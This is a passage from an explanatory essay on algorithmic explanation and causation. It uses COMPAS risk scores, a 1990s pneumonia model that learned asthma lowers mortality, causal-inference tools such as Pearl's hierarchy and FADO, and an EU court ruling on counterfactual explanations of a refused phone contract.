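The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders with a higher-risk score, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders with a low score. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people with a higher-risk score who reoffend, and p is the share of the group who reoffend. In ProPublica's data, p was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Even if PPV and FNR had been identical for the two groups, FPR would have been 63% higher for black defendants.

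The value of p depends on who is in the sample. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had applied its two-year cutoff only to people who did not reoffend, and so kept too many reoffenders. Correcting this lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45% to 36%. The 63% and 59% are therefore too high, but the false positive and false negative rates hardly change, because each is calculated within only one of those two groups.

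### What the comparison holds fixed

Error rates alone do not show whether black and white defendants with similar records receive similar scores. To find out, ProPublica fitted a logistic regression to 6,172 defendants. This method estimates how the odds of a higher-risk score (the chance of getting one divided by the chance of not getting one) change with each trait while the others stay the same. With some terms left out, the result was

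$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=-1.526+0.477\,(\text{black})+0.269\,(\text{priors})+1.308\,(\text{under }25)-1.356\,(\text{over }45)+\dots$$

P is the probability of a higher-risk score, and "priors" is the number of previous offences. The remaining terms cover sex, other racial groups, whether the charge was a misdemeanour, and whether the person later reoffended.

ProPublica summarised the race term by saying that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than comparable white defendants. The 45% applies to a man between 25 and 45 with no priors and a felony charge who does not reoffend. The formula gives him a 17.9% chance of a higher score if he is white and 25.9% if he is black. With five priors, the chances are 45.5% and 57.3%, a relative difference of only 26%. The odds ratio is about 1.6 in both cases, so it is the better number to follow as the controls change.

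| Held fixed | Black defendants with a higher-risk score | White defendants with a higher-risk score | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.8% | 34.8% | 2.7 |
| Did not reoffend | 44.8% | 23.5% | 2.7 |
| Did reoffend | 72.0% | 52.3% | 2.3 |
| Reoffending, sex, priors, type of charge and age in three bands | depends on the person | depends on the person | 1.6 |

The first three rows follow from ProPublica's counts for the 7,214 people, and the last comes from the regression on the slightly smaller sample. Accounting for later reoffending barely weakens the association with race, but adding age and criminal history weakens it a great deal.

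With enough controls the association would disappear, as the one between career gaps and rejection did among applicants with the same job length. In symbols, C screens off A from B if

$$P(B\mid A,C)=P(B\mid C)$$

Apart from clerical errors and differences in the local population used for comparison, a COMPAS score depends only on its inputs. Whatever the weights are, race therefore makes no further difference to the score once all the inputs are held fixed. Any racial gap that remains in a regression comes from inputs that the analyst left out or measured too crudely, so no regression of this kind could have shown that COMPAS uses race. A ratio of exactly 1 would not have shown that the score was fair either, because an analyst could get that ratio by controlling for how hard people find it to earn more than the minimum wage, which may be what a critic objects to.

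### How age changes the result

Rudin and colleagues argued that ProPublica had measured age too crudely, because its regression sorted people into three bands and treated everyone between 25 and 45 alike. To find out how COMPAS uses age, they relied on its documentation, which indicates that only the two age variables can lower a score and everything else can only raise it. If so, the lowest score at each age should belong to someone with no criminal history or other risk factors, and should show the contribution of age alone.

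Rudin, Wang and Coker plotted raw scores against age and found that the lower edge of the plot bends at about 33 and again at about 50. It would be a straight line under the formula in the company's practitioner's guide, which gives age a constant weight. Each additional year of age lowers the raw score by 0.056 points up to 33, by 0.033 from 33 to 50, and by 0.021 after that. By these estimates, age alone makes a 25-year-old's raw score about 0.84 points higher than a 45-year-old's, although ProPublica's regression put them in the same age band. In an earlier version of the paper, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) report a median age at assessment of 27 for black defendants and 33 for white defendants. Black defendants within the band were probably younger on average too, so the race coefficient would have included some of the effect of age.

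The 2018 version also shows how strong this effect can be, using a rule that predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or younger and nobody else. Once a defendant's age is known, race makes no difference to the prediction. Yet the rule's false positive rate is about 10 percentage points higher for black defendants, and its false negative rate is about 10 points higher for white defendants. The gap in false positive rates for COMPAS is 21 points, about twice as large, so both versions' abstracts overstate the case when they call such a rule as "unfair" as COMPAS by ProPublica's definition.

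For their main test, Rudin and colleagues subtracted the estimated age curve from everyone's score and tried to predict what was left from criminal history and age, with and without race. Including race reduced the typical error from 0.573 to 0.562 raw score points with a linear model, and from 0.521 to 0.506 with boosted decision trees, a more flexible method. They judged these reductions negligible and concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are known.

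However, small gains in accuracy can hide a noticeable difference between groups. In the linear model, race accounts for 0.573² − 0.562², or about 0.0125, of the variance. Two equal-sized groups whose averages differ by g contribute g²/4 to the variance, so if all of that variance came from two such groups that were otherwise alike, their average scores would differ by about 0.22 points. Four years of age make the same difference for someone in their twenties. The calculation is rough, and the gap may come entirely from the questions about work and drugs, which the researchers couldn't see. But it suggests that modeling age better shrinks the association with race without removing it.

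The age curve for the general score also calls for caution because it rests on about 100 people whom the researchers assumed to have no other risk factors. They had data on every item in the criminal involvement subscale but on none of the 22 items in the other two subscales. After they subtracted the effect of age, criminal history explained surprisingly little of what remained of the score. This may be partly because they counted charges, whereas COMPAS counts arrests. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020), a reply to critics, reports a somewhat clearer pattern when the researchers counted arrests instead.

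Northpointe told the researchers that the formula in its guide was only an informal description and that explaining how it transforms variables was beyond the guide's scope. The researchers took this as a sign that they were right about age. Their objection to ProPublica is sound on the point that matters most here. A race coefficient in a regression doesn't show that race or a proxy for it drives the score, because a model without race can be almost as accurate with slightly different controls.

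### What a defendant can learn from a correlation

A statement such as "black defendants are more likely to get a high score" is incomplete without a population, a reference class within it and a list of controls. The reference class is the group whose rate is supposed to apply to the individual. For example, a black man of 26 who has two priors and a felony charge, and who will not reoffend, belongs to several such groups. Of all 7,214 defendants, 46% had a higher-risk score. Of the black defendants, 59% did, and of the black defendants who did not reoffend, 45% did. ProPublica's regression gives 37% for someone with his combination of traits. He belongs to all four groups, and none of the figures is more truly his than the others. The 45% and 37% figures also depend on the fact that he did not reoffend, which nobody could have known when the software scored him.

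The philosopher Wesley Salmon thought there was a right class. In his 1971 account, we explain an event by dividing a population by every factor that changes the probability of the outcome, until no further division changes it. Salmon called the resulting classes homogeneous. The explanation consists of the probability in each class and the individual's class. This rules out irrelevant factors. If a man takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant, the pills do not explain it, because they do not change the probability among men. The account can also explain unlikely events, since a factor can change the probability of an outcome without making it likely.

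Salmon later stopped believing that statistical relevance explains anything on its own. A storm is more probable when a barometer falls, but the falling barometer doesn't explain the storm. Once we know that the air pressure has dropped, the barometer reading doesn't change the probability of a storm. By 1984 he held that such statistical relations are evidence of causes, and that the causes explain the event.

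Salmon's change of mind is easy to understand in the case of COMPAS. If we divide defendants by all the inputs, everyone in a class gets the same score, and the probability of a higher-risk score is 0 or 1. The full list of classes is then the secret formula written out as a table. Salmon's original account would therefore give a good explanation only by becoming a description of the model. With any coarser division, such as by race and three age bands, the classes still mix people whose inputs differ, and the frequencies may reflect things the analyst has not measured. If two inputs always occur together, even a complete table cannot show which one the formula uses.

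A defendant may need to know whether a particular entry affected their score. Rudin and colleagues describe the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner whose parole board turned him down after a COMPAS assessment that contained a mistake. They report that he noticed the mistake only afterwards, and could not get the decision changed because he could not show that the mistake had affected his score. A study of every other prisoner's score would not have helped him much. He needed someone with access to the software to correct the entry and recalculate the score, which would have shown in a few minutes whether the mistake had changed it.

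The information defendants get does little to show which traits go with a high score. In *Loomis*, a 2016 sentencing case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court required reports containing a COMPAS score to include a written warning about its limitations. As Rudin and colleagues point out, the warning says that the company treats its method as proprietary and does not disclose how it weighs the factors.

### When the correlation is the answer

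Salmon's doubts apply to explanations of individual events. Someone at the county could instead ask whether black defendants who do not reoffend get higher-risk scores nearly twice as often as white ones, or why they do. These questions are about groups. A frequency answers the first directly and is a necessary start on the second. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* defends the regression on these grounds. Northpointe had called the regression badly specified, and ProPublica replied that it wanted to know whether race went with a high score after accounting for other differences, not to predict who would reoffend.

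If the regression is read as a comparison between groups, it is reasonable to control for later reoffending, because this addresses the objection that black defendants had higher scores because they reoffended more. Including it would be wrong in a reconstruction of the formula, since COMPAS could not have used information about what defendants did after they were scored. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016), in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, concluded that ProPublica had failed to show that COMPAS itself is racially biased. This is correct if "itself" refers to the formula, but the error rates still differed. Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely than white defendants who did not reoffend to receive a score that could keep them in jail before trial.

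The choice of controls is then partly a moral one. Rudin and colleagues argue that by controlling for age and criminal history, ProPublica implied that a score based only on those two things would be fair, which would make the raw error rates irrelevant. That doesn't follow, because an analyst can hold age fixed to find out how much of a gap it accounts for without approving of its use. Previous arrests are a harder case because, if police arrest black people more often for the same behaviour, comparing defendants with equal numbers of arrests hides part of that unequal treatment. People may therefore accept every number in the table above and still disagree about whether COMPAS is biased, because they disagree about which row matters.

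### Showing people different explanations

Two studies have tested how people react to such answers. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) ran three experiments in which participants read about decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, along with an explanation, and judged how just the decisions were. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge and colleagues (2019) adapted the same four styles of explanation to a model they had trained on the COMPAS data, and showed the explanations to more than 160 workers on the online platform Mechanical Turk. They chose criminal justice because it provokes strong reactions even in people with no connection to the courts.

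| Style | What the participant learns | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Input influence | How strongly each feature counts for or against the outcome | Causal, if the figures come from the model |
| Sensitivity | Which change to a feature would have changed the outcome | Causal |
| Demographic | How often people with the same traits get this outcome | Correlational |
| Case-based | A similar person in the training data and what happened to them | Data-set, but only in part |

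The case-based style is only a partial answer because the most similar record may not have influenced the decision. None of the styles deals with the statistical question or the representation question, so participants had no chance to say whether learning about the target variable, for instance, would have changed their view.

Binns and colleagues found that the style of explanation mattered mainly when the same person saw several styles. When people saw only one style repeatedly, differences between the scenarios obscured any effect of the explanation. They concluded that there may be no best way to explain an algorithmic decision. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to choose a style by asking people how fair a decision seems, because a real defendant gets one explanation and has nothing to compare it with.

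Dodge and colleagues found that people judged the model less fair when they saw case-based explanations, perhaps because one similar person seems a weak basis for a prediction. The explanation styles also revealed different problems. Unlike COMPAS, the experimental model could use race as an input, and changing only a defendant's race would have reversed some predictions. A sensitivity explanation shows this directly, while a demographic one gives only group frequencies, which aren't enough for a reader to work it out. Problems that affected the whole model were easier to notice with other styles. Participants' existing views about whether algorithms can be fair also influenced their reactions.

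In these experiments, members of the public judged other people's cases, and a fairness rating doesn't show that someone understood the explanation. An explanation that makes an unfair model seem fair is arguably harmful. In the more recent trial by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, some explanations raised fraud analysts' confidence but not their accuracy, which suggests a similar danger. This result fits the older finding that the form of an explanation can alter people's attitudes, but the trial did not measure fairness, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the ranking of explanation styles.

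The 2025 study *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* reports that users never asked how the algorithm works, which is compatible with the older results. Binns and colleagues found that their participants' recurring concerns included arbitrariness, indignity and generalisation, meaning the use of other people's behaviour to judge an individual. The participants were asking whether the method was a proper way to treat someone, which requires no interest in weights or code. A demographic explanation is likely to provoke the complaint about generalisation because it describes what happened to others like the person. Answering that complaint means defending the use of group patterns for individual decisions. This defence is part of the statistical question, and none of the four explanation styles provides it.

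## A pneumonia patient with asthma: causes in the model and causes in the world

In the 1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh read one of their own models and found a rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma are less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The rule matched the hospital records, but a hospital that acted on it could have sent home the patients who most needed care.

### How the rule came to light

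The group wanted to identify patients whom doctors could safely treat at home, which would be cheaper and usually more comfortable. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) describes data on 14,199 adults with pneumonia, discharged from 78 hospitals in 23 American states between July 1987 and December 1988. Each record had 46 features, including age, asthma, blood tests and chest X-ray findings, and showed whether the patient had died in hospital, as about 11% did. The researchers trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 of the records and tested them on the other 4,352.

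One of the eight was a set of if-then rules. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes how one program generated many candidate rules, such as one rating anyone with a systolic blood pressure below 60 as high risk. A second program then chose among them, counting a death among "low risk" patients as a worse error than a survivor among "high risk" ones. When the first error counted 30 times as much as the second, the chosen rules rated 1,521 of the test patients as low risk, and 15 of those died, which was close to the 1% death rate the clinicians were aiming for.

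Rich Caruana, who had worked on the project, explained the asthma rule in a 2015 paper with Lou and colleagues, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The project's neural networks were its most accurate models and had presumably learned the same pattern. The researchers knew several ways to correct it, but they chose logistic regression for use on patients because they could not tell what other dangerous patterns the networks had learned. They gave up little accuracy on these records, since Cooper and colleagues found that the error rates of all eight models were within one percentage point of each other.

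Caruana and colleagues returned to the same records with a newer kind of model that people can still read:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{(i,j)} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

Here p is the predicted probability of death. Each curve f_j shows how much one feature adds to the score, and each f_ij does the same for a pair of features. The age curve, for example, adds −0.27 for patients under 50 and +0.35 for a patient of 86, a difference that nearly doubles the odds of death. The model was slightly more accurate than the four others in the comparison. Its terms for asthma, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain were all negative, and nobody had noticed the last two patterns in the 1990s. The model also predicted a lower risk for patients who had no result for a common kidney test, probably because doctors tend not to order it for people who look healthy.

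### Why the model gave a low score

Suppose this model rates a patient with asthma as low risk, and she asks why. We can change "asthma" in her record to "no", leave everything else the same and run the model again. Her risk score rises, so asthma is a cause of her low score in the model. This test needs no medical knowledge, and its result is exact.

We have to decide what counts as leaving everything else alone. One of the 46 features is the number of diseases a patient has, and the table of variables in Cooper and colleagues shows that asthma is one of the ten diseases it counts. If asthma is her only one, changing just the asthma entry produces a patient who has one disease but none of the ten. Changing the count to zero as well would then lower the score by some amount. What happens when we change one entry and what happens when we change both are different questions about the model,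 and we can answer both by running it.

### Why the patients survived

She may instead be asking what makes people like her more likely to live. We can show the possible causes in a causal graph, which has an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Asthma has an arrow to death, because it makes pneumonia more dangerous, and another to intensive care, because doctors respond to the patient's history. Intensive care has an arrow to death, because it prevents deaths. The severity of the pneumonia has arrows to both intensive care and death. Caruana (2017) adds in a set of slides that people with asthma often seek care sooner, which gives another route from asthma to survival.

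Some invented numbers show how these arrows can produce the rule. For simplicity, suppose that everyone's pneumonia is equally severe.

| | Share who get intensive care | Deaths with intensive care | Deaths with ordinary care | Deaths overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 90% | 6% | 30% | 8.4% |
| No asthma | 20% | 4% | 12% | 10.4% |

Patients with asthma are more likely to die than patients without it under either kind of care, but they are less likely to die overall because most of them get the better care. None of the 46 features recorded treatment, so a model trained on such records could learn only the overall death rates in the last column.

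The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a notation for keeping such questions apart, which he explains in *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning* (2019). P(death | asthma) is the probability of death given that we observe asthma. P(death | do(asthma)) is the probability of death if we intervene and give the patient asthma. The two can differ because observing that someone has asthma also tells us about other things that tend to accompany it.

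Age is an easy example. Suppose asthma had no effect on anyone's survival, that 5% of young patients and 15% of old ones died, and that half of all patients were young but 80% of those with asthma were. Then P(death | asthma) would be 7%. To find P(death | do(asthma)), we use the age mix of all patients, because giving people asthma would not make them younger:

$$P(\text{death}\mid do(\text{asthma}))=\sum_{z}P(\text{death}\mid \text{asthma},z)\,P(z)$$

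Here z is the age group, and the answer is 10%. Age is a confounder, a factor that affects the outcome and is also connected to asthma by a route other than asthma's effects.

The Pittsburgh models learned P(death | asthma), which is 8.4% in the table above. Replacing it with P(death | do(asthma)) would not help the doctors, because the table has no confounder and that probability is also 8.4%. If somebody could give a patient asthma, her doctors would still notice and send her to intensive care. "Asthma does not protect" is true only when we hold the care fixed. P(death | do(asthma), do(ordinary care)) is 30%, compared with 12% for patients without asthma. A doctor deciding whether to admit a patient instead needs P(death | asthma, do(home)), because the doctor can choose the treatment but not the asthma. Caruana and colleagues make the same qualification when they say that patients with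 asthma are at much higher risk "if not hospitalized".

Caruana and colleagues attribute the higher survival of patients with asthma to intensive care, but they report no death rates by type of care, so their explanation depends on what doctors know about asthma. These patients may also have been less ill to begin with, in ways the features missed. The records cover only people admitted to hospital, and doctors may admit people with asthma even when their pneumonia is mild. If so, treatment would explain less of their survival, but the rule would be no safer for deciding whom to send home.

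The data in both 1990s papers included no outpatients, so the researchers had to assume that patients with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Both papers acknowledged this weakness. The assumption fails for patients with asthma if their risk was low because of the care they received in hospital.

### Pearl's three levels

Pearl sorts questions into three levels. Information from one level can answer questions at that level or below it, but not above it.

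| Level | Notation | Question about asthma | What an answer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | $P(y\mid x)$ | How often do pneumonia patients with asthma die? | A representative sample of records |
| Intervention | $P(y\mid do(x),z)$ | How often would they die if we sent them home? | A randomised experiment, or suitable records and a causal graph that someone can defend |
| Counterfactual | $P(y_x\mid x',y')$ | This patient had intensive care and survived. Would she have died at home? | Knowledge of how the causes work in individual cases |

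In the last row, x′ and y′ are what actually happened, and y_x is the outcome there would have been under x.

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, proved that for almost every system of causes, data from one level are not enough to answer every question at the higher levels. They describe such a system with a structural causal model, in which a function sets the value of each variable from its direct causes and background factors, and the background factors have a probability distribution. Anyone who knows the full model can calculate the answer to a question at any level.

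The patient's question is much easier to answer about the model than about the illness. The people who run a pneumonia model have its complete formula, so they can run it with different inputs to find out what would have changed the score, but nobody has a complete formula for how pneumonia will affect a patient.

An experiment could show what happens to patients sent home. Cooper and colleagues ruled out randomly choosing who goes to hospital, because some very ill people would have ended up at home. They suggested randomising which doctors had the prediction tool. That trial could show whether the tool was safe to use, but it would not isolate the effect of asthma.

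A causal graph can sometimes replace the experiment. If severity were the only confounder, we could calculate the risk at home with the same kind of formula as before, using severity instead of age. But this requires the death rate of asthma patients treated at home at each level of severity. The hospital records included no such patients, so we could not calculate the risk from them even with the correct graph. The researchers planned to use another study, which had followed both inpatients and outpatients.

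The graph also needs support from outside the data. Pearl gives an example with three variables and an arrow between every pair. No pattern in the records could contradict that graph, so the estimate is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it.

Even an experiment cannot fully answer questions at the third level. Suppose a trial found that 6% of patients with asthma die if treated in intensive care and 30% die if treated at home. Of 100 patients in intensive care, 94 survive. If the six who died would also have died at home, intensive care saved 24 of the survivors, and if none of the six would have died at home, it saved 30. The chance that it saved any particular survivor could therefore be anything from 26% to 32%. A larger trial would not narrow this range, because nobody can observe the same patient in both places.

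### Estimating causal effects from one table

Analysts often have a table of records and no experiment. Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, presented a neural network that estimates causal effects from such a table. For each feature X_i and outcome Y, they define the feature intervention effect as

$$\Delta_i=E[Y\mid do(X_i=\text{high})]-E[Y\mid do(X_i=\text{low})]$$

The high and low values are one standard deviation above and below the feature's mean. The effect is the average outcome if someone set the feature to the high value for everybody, minus the average if they set it to the low value. This difference is then divided by the standard deviation of Y, so that effects on different outcomes are on the same scale.

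Flaxman and colleagues trained the network on tables simulated from randomly generated structural causal models. They knew the true effects in each model, and training brought the network's estimates closer to those effects. Given a new table, the network estimates the effects of all the features at once.

They compared FADO with SHAP on five small causal structures. Researchers argue over two versions of SHAP, both of which measure how a feature contributes to a prediction. The figures are averages over 50 random examples of each structure.

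| Structure | Feature | True effect | SHAP | FADO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct cause: X → Y | X | 1.33 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Common cause: Z → X and Z → Y | X | 0 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Chain: X → M → Y | X | 1.08 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Chain: X → M → Y | M | 1.58 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Effect of the outcome: Y → X | X | 0 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| Shared effect (collider): X → C ← Y | C | 0 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

Prediction and causation agree for the direct cause, and also for the common cause, because X adds little to a model that includes Z. In the chain, X has a large effect on the outcome but adds barely anything to a model that already includes M. In the last two structures, features are useful for prediction but have no effect on the outcome. A death certificate, for example, is excellent evidence that someone has died, but it did not cause the death. FADO gets the pattern right in all five structures, although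 it underestimates the real effects, in some cases by half.

Asthma leads to intensive care, which improves survival, but the data have no column for intensive care, so the model's estimate for asthma includes the benefit of that treatment. FADO would not necessarily have exposed the problem, because it is defined by changing one feature and letting everything downstream respond, including the doctors. In the invented hospital above, a perfect estimate of the feature intervention effect would still show asthma lowering the death rate from 10.4% to 8.4%.

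Hidden confounders make FADO less accurate. On 500 new simulated systems with five features each, its estimates had a correlation of 0.98 with the true effects when the relationships were linear, the noise was not Gaussian (bell-shaped) and there were no hidden confounders. With hidden confounders, the correlation was 0.83. SHAP's correlations were 0.51 and 0.48, but it was designed to measure something else. These tests favour FADO because the systems came from the same families as its training data. In a separate comparison with hidden confounders, a method that received the true causal model reached 0.94 while FADO reached 0.80, which gives a rough idea of how much a correct graph improves accuracy.

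Another difficulty arises when several causal models fit the data equally well. If two variables have a linear relationship with Gaussian noise, "X causes Y" and "Y causes X" can produce exactly the same records, and collecting more does not help tell them apart. FADO then averages over the possible models according to how common they were in its training. If half of them have an effect of 1 and half have none, the estimate will be near 0.5, which is wrong under all of them. For linear systems of this kind, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true effect only 39% of the time.

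FADO also performed poorly on data from a real marketing experiment, in which a company had emailed customers at random and recorded who visited its website. Flaxman and colleagues added a column that was the outcome plus noise, so it could not have affected anything. FADO estimated an effect of 1.03 for this column and −0.01 for the email, which was too low. They conclude that FADO ranks features reliably but doesn't measure the size of effects accurately. But FADO ranked a column with no effect above the email, which casts some doubt on the ranking too. FADO did better on 124 other randomised trials, where its estimates of the treatment effect had a correlation of 0.85 with the trial results. For now, it seems more useful for suggesting which effects to investigate than for settling a case like the asthma rule.

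### Misreading the answer

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, argue that explainable AI by default "explains the model, not the world", and sort the resulting confusions into a two-by-two scheme. Here we apply the scheme to the pneumonia model, supposing that patients who carry inhalers tend to get low scores. The model has no column for inhalers.

| | Conclusion about the model | Conclusion about the world |
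|---|---|---|
| From a cause in the model | Correct: having asthma lowers the score | Error: having asthma lowers the score, so asthma protects patients |
| From a correlation | Error: people with inhalers get low scores, so the model must count inhalers in their favour | Error: people with inhalers get low scores, so carrying an inhaler protects them |

A hospital that sent asthma patients home because of their scores would be making the error at the top right. The error at the bottom left resembles one that people can make about COMPAS, when they see that race correlates with high scores and conclude that race must be in the formula.

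The scheme lists mistakes more than possible answers. It has no place for a correct causal statement about the world, such as "intensive care saved these patients", because no explanation of the model alone could establish one. It also omits the reverse mistake, which Afroogh and colleagues discuss elsewhere as a form of confirmation bias. People tend to assume that a model relies on whatever they themselves consider important. A doctor who knows that asthma is dangerous might assume that the model rates these patients as high risk, and never check.

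Whether the asthma term is a mistake depends on what the model is used for. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says the original model is good for health insurers but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the care they normally get, and P(death | asthma) is the right figure for that.

For doctors, Caruana and colleagues suggest setting the asthma term to zero or making it positive. Deleting the column and retraining the model could be less effective, because related features such as wheezing might pick up part of the pattern. If the hospital makes the term positive, it can tell the patient that asthma raised her score. That would be true of the repaired model, and it would correctly suggest that asthma raises her risk at home. But a doctor would have to choose the size of the term,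 because it can't be determined from the hospital records.

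## A refused phone contract: which personal data would have changed the result

A customer rejected by a company can't rerun its model as the pneumonia researchers could, but EU law entitles her to some help from the company. The leading case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman called CK in the court papers.

### Two scores for one customer

The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The phrase comes from Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her more. It lost in October 2019. But Vienna City Council, which had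 to enforce the ruling, decided that CK had already received enough information, so she had to sue again.

The company had told CK that it gave certain sociodemographic data "equal weighting". The Vienna court hearing her second case saw clear signs that the company's information did not match the facts. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the eventual ruling in her case by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), describes the contradiction. The score the company showed her indicated very good credit standing, while the assessment behind the refusal treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. An accurate explanation of the score she was shown would have been no use to her, because that score had not led to the refusal.

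The Vienna court appointed an expert to say what CK should receive. The expert asked for the personal data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, the value CK got for each factor, and the intervals within which different people get the same value. The expert also wanted the company to hand over other people's results so that CK could check all this. Richard de la Tour (2024), the advocate general in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, writes that this meant at least 25 comparable profiles calculated by the same rule. An advocate general is an adviser who proposes an answer before the judges decide.

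### What the Court of Justice required

On 27 February 2025 the Court held that CK could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The word "actually" helps her because, if the Vienna court confirms that there were two different results, the company has to explain how it reached the one the operator used and why the other differed.

Neither a formula alone nor a detailed description of every step meets this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. A company can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse. Article 22 of the GDPR lets people contest certain fully automated decisions and give their point of view, and the Court reasoned that they can hardly do so if they don't understand the reasons for the decision. This argument works well for someone reading the explanation alone, but less well for someone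 who could use the formula, with a statistician's help, to check whether the explanation was true.

The Court then suggested that the Vienna court could find an explanation clear enough if it showed CK to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, though the Court presented it as one acceptable option and did not say how to choose the changes to her data.

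Richard de la Tour had proposed that the company should describe its criteria and their weighting, and that CK should be able to verify a "causal link" between the method and the result. The Court adopted his phrase "genuine right to an explanation" but neither requirement, so national courts had to decide whether people are entitled to know the weights.

The Court rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied people access to information whenever it would compromise a trade secret. A company that claims a trade secret must now show the information to the data protection authority or a court. That body weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much to pass on, so it may see the formula without disclosing it to CK.

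### How software finds the nearest accepted applicant

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed explanations of this kind in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). They wanted to help people understand a decision, contest it, or learn what to change to get a better one, all without the company having to disclose its formula. Their method looks for the input closest to the person's own that would get the desired result:

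$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

Here x is the person's row of features, x′ is an altered copy, f(x′) is the model's output for the copy, and y′ is the output the person wanted. The first term grows as the output gets further from y′, and the second, the distance d, grows as the copy gets further from the original. The number λ sets how much the first term counts. In practice, the software starts with a small λ and raises it until the output is close enough to y′.

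Suppose a lender gives applicants one point for every €100 of monthly income and three points for every year in their current job, and accepts anyone with at least 36 points. An applicant who earns €2,400 a month and has been in her job for two years gets 24 + 6 = 30 points, so the lender refuses her. The software may change only her income, and it counts a rise of €600 as a distance of 1. It stops at €2,917 when λ is 0.1, at €2,992 when λ is 1 and at €2,999 when λ is 10. As λ increases, the result approaches €3,000, the income that would give her exactly 36 points.

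Once it may also change her years in the job, the software has to compare euros with years. Wachter and her colleagues suggest this distance:

$$d(x,x')=\sum_k\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

MAD stands for median absolute deviation. To find it for income, we take each applicant's distance from the median income, and then the median of those distances. Dividing by it makes a change count for less if applicants differ a lot on that feature. Suppose the MAD is €600 for income and two years for time in the job. Then the applicant has several ways to reach 36 points:

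| Change | Points | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| €600 more a month | 30 + 6 = 36 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Two more years in the job | 24 + 12 = 36 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| €300 more a month and one more year | 27 + 9 = 36 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 |

All three are equally near, and so is every other mix of the two changes that brings her to exactly 36 points. The lender could truthfully tell her that she was refused because she earns too little, or because she has not been in her job long enough.

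Exact ties like this are rare, but small choices can determine which change is nearest. If the other applicants' incomes were more alike, with a MAD of €400, the extra income would be 1.5 away and the extra years would be nearest. If the MAD were €800, the extra income would be nearest, at 0.75. The applicant and the formula are the same in both cases. Squaring the two parts before adding them, which measures distance in a straight line, would make the mixed change in the last row the single nearest. She would then have two things to change where one would do, which is partly why Wachter and her colleagues preferred to add the parts without squaring.

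In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020), Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan objected that the distribution of applicants is a poor guide to how hard a change is for a particular person. Two years in a job may be easy for someone with a secure position but impossible for someone on a six-month contract. They also warned that whoever picks the counterfactual gains power over the person who receives it. A lender could pick the one that draws least attention to a feature it would rather not discuss.

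One remedy is to give people several counterfactuals. Ramaravind Mothilal, Amit Sharma and Chenhao Tan (2020) designed a method, DiCE, that looks for counterfactuals that are close to the person's actual data but different from one another. But each additional counterfactual reveals more of the formula. From the first two rows of the table, the applicant can work out that a year in her job counts as much as €300 of monthly income. Someone who collected enough of these explanations could reconstruct all of a simple score, which would revive the argument about trade secrets.

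### Why a true counterfactual can be bad advice

Suppose the lender tells the applicant that she would have passed with an income of €3,000. She moves to a new employer who pays that much and applies again, but her time in the current job has gone back to zero. She now gets 30 + 0 = 30 points, the same as before, and the lender refuses her again.

The explanation was true, since an applicant with an income of €3,000 and two years in the job does pass. It changed her income and kept her time in the job fixed, which is the right way to find a cause in the model. But in practice, the easiest way for her to raise her income was to change jobs, which also reset her time in the job. To pass straight after changing jobs, she would have needed €3,600.

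Ignoring causal links can also make a change look harder than it is. Suppose she stays with her employer, who raises her monthly pay by €12.50 every month. Under the counterfactual, she needs two more years there. But after 16 months she earns €2,600 and has been there for three years and four months, which gives her 26 + 10 = 36 points. She could therefore apply eight months sooner than the counterfactual implies.

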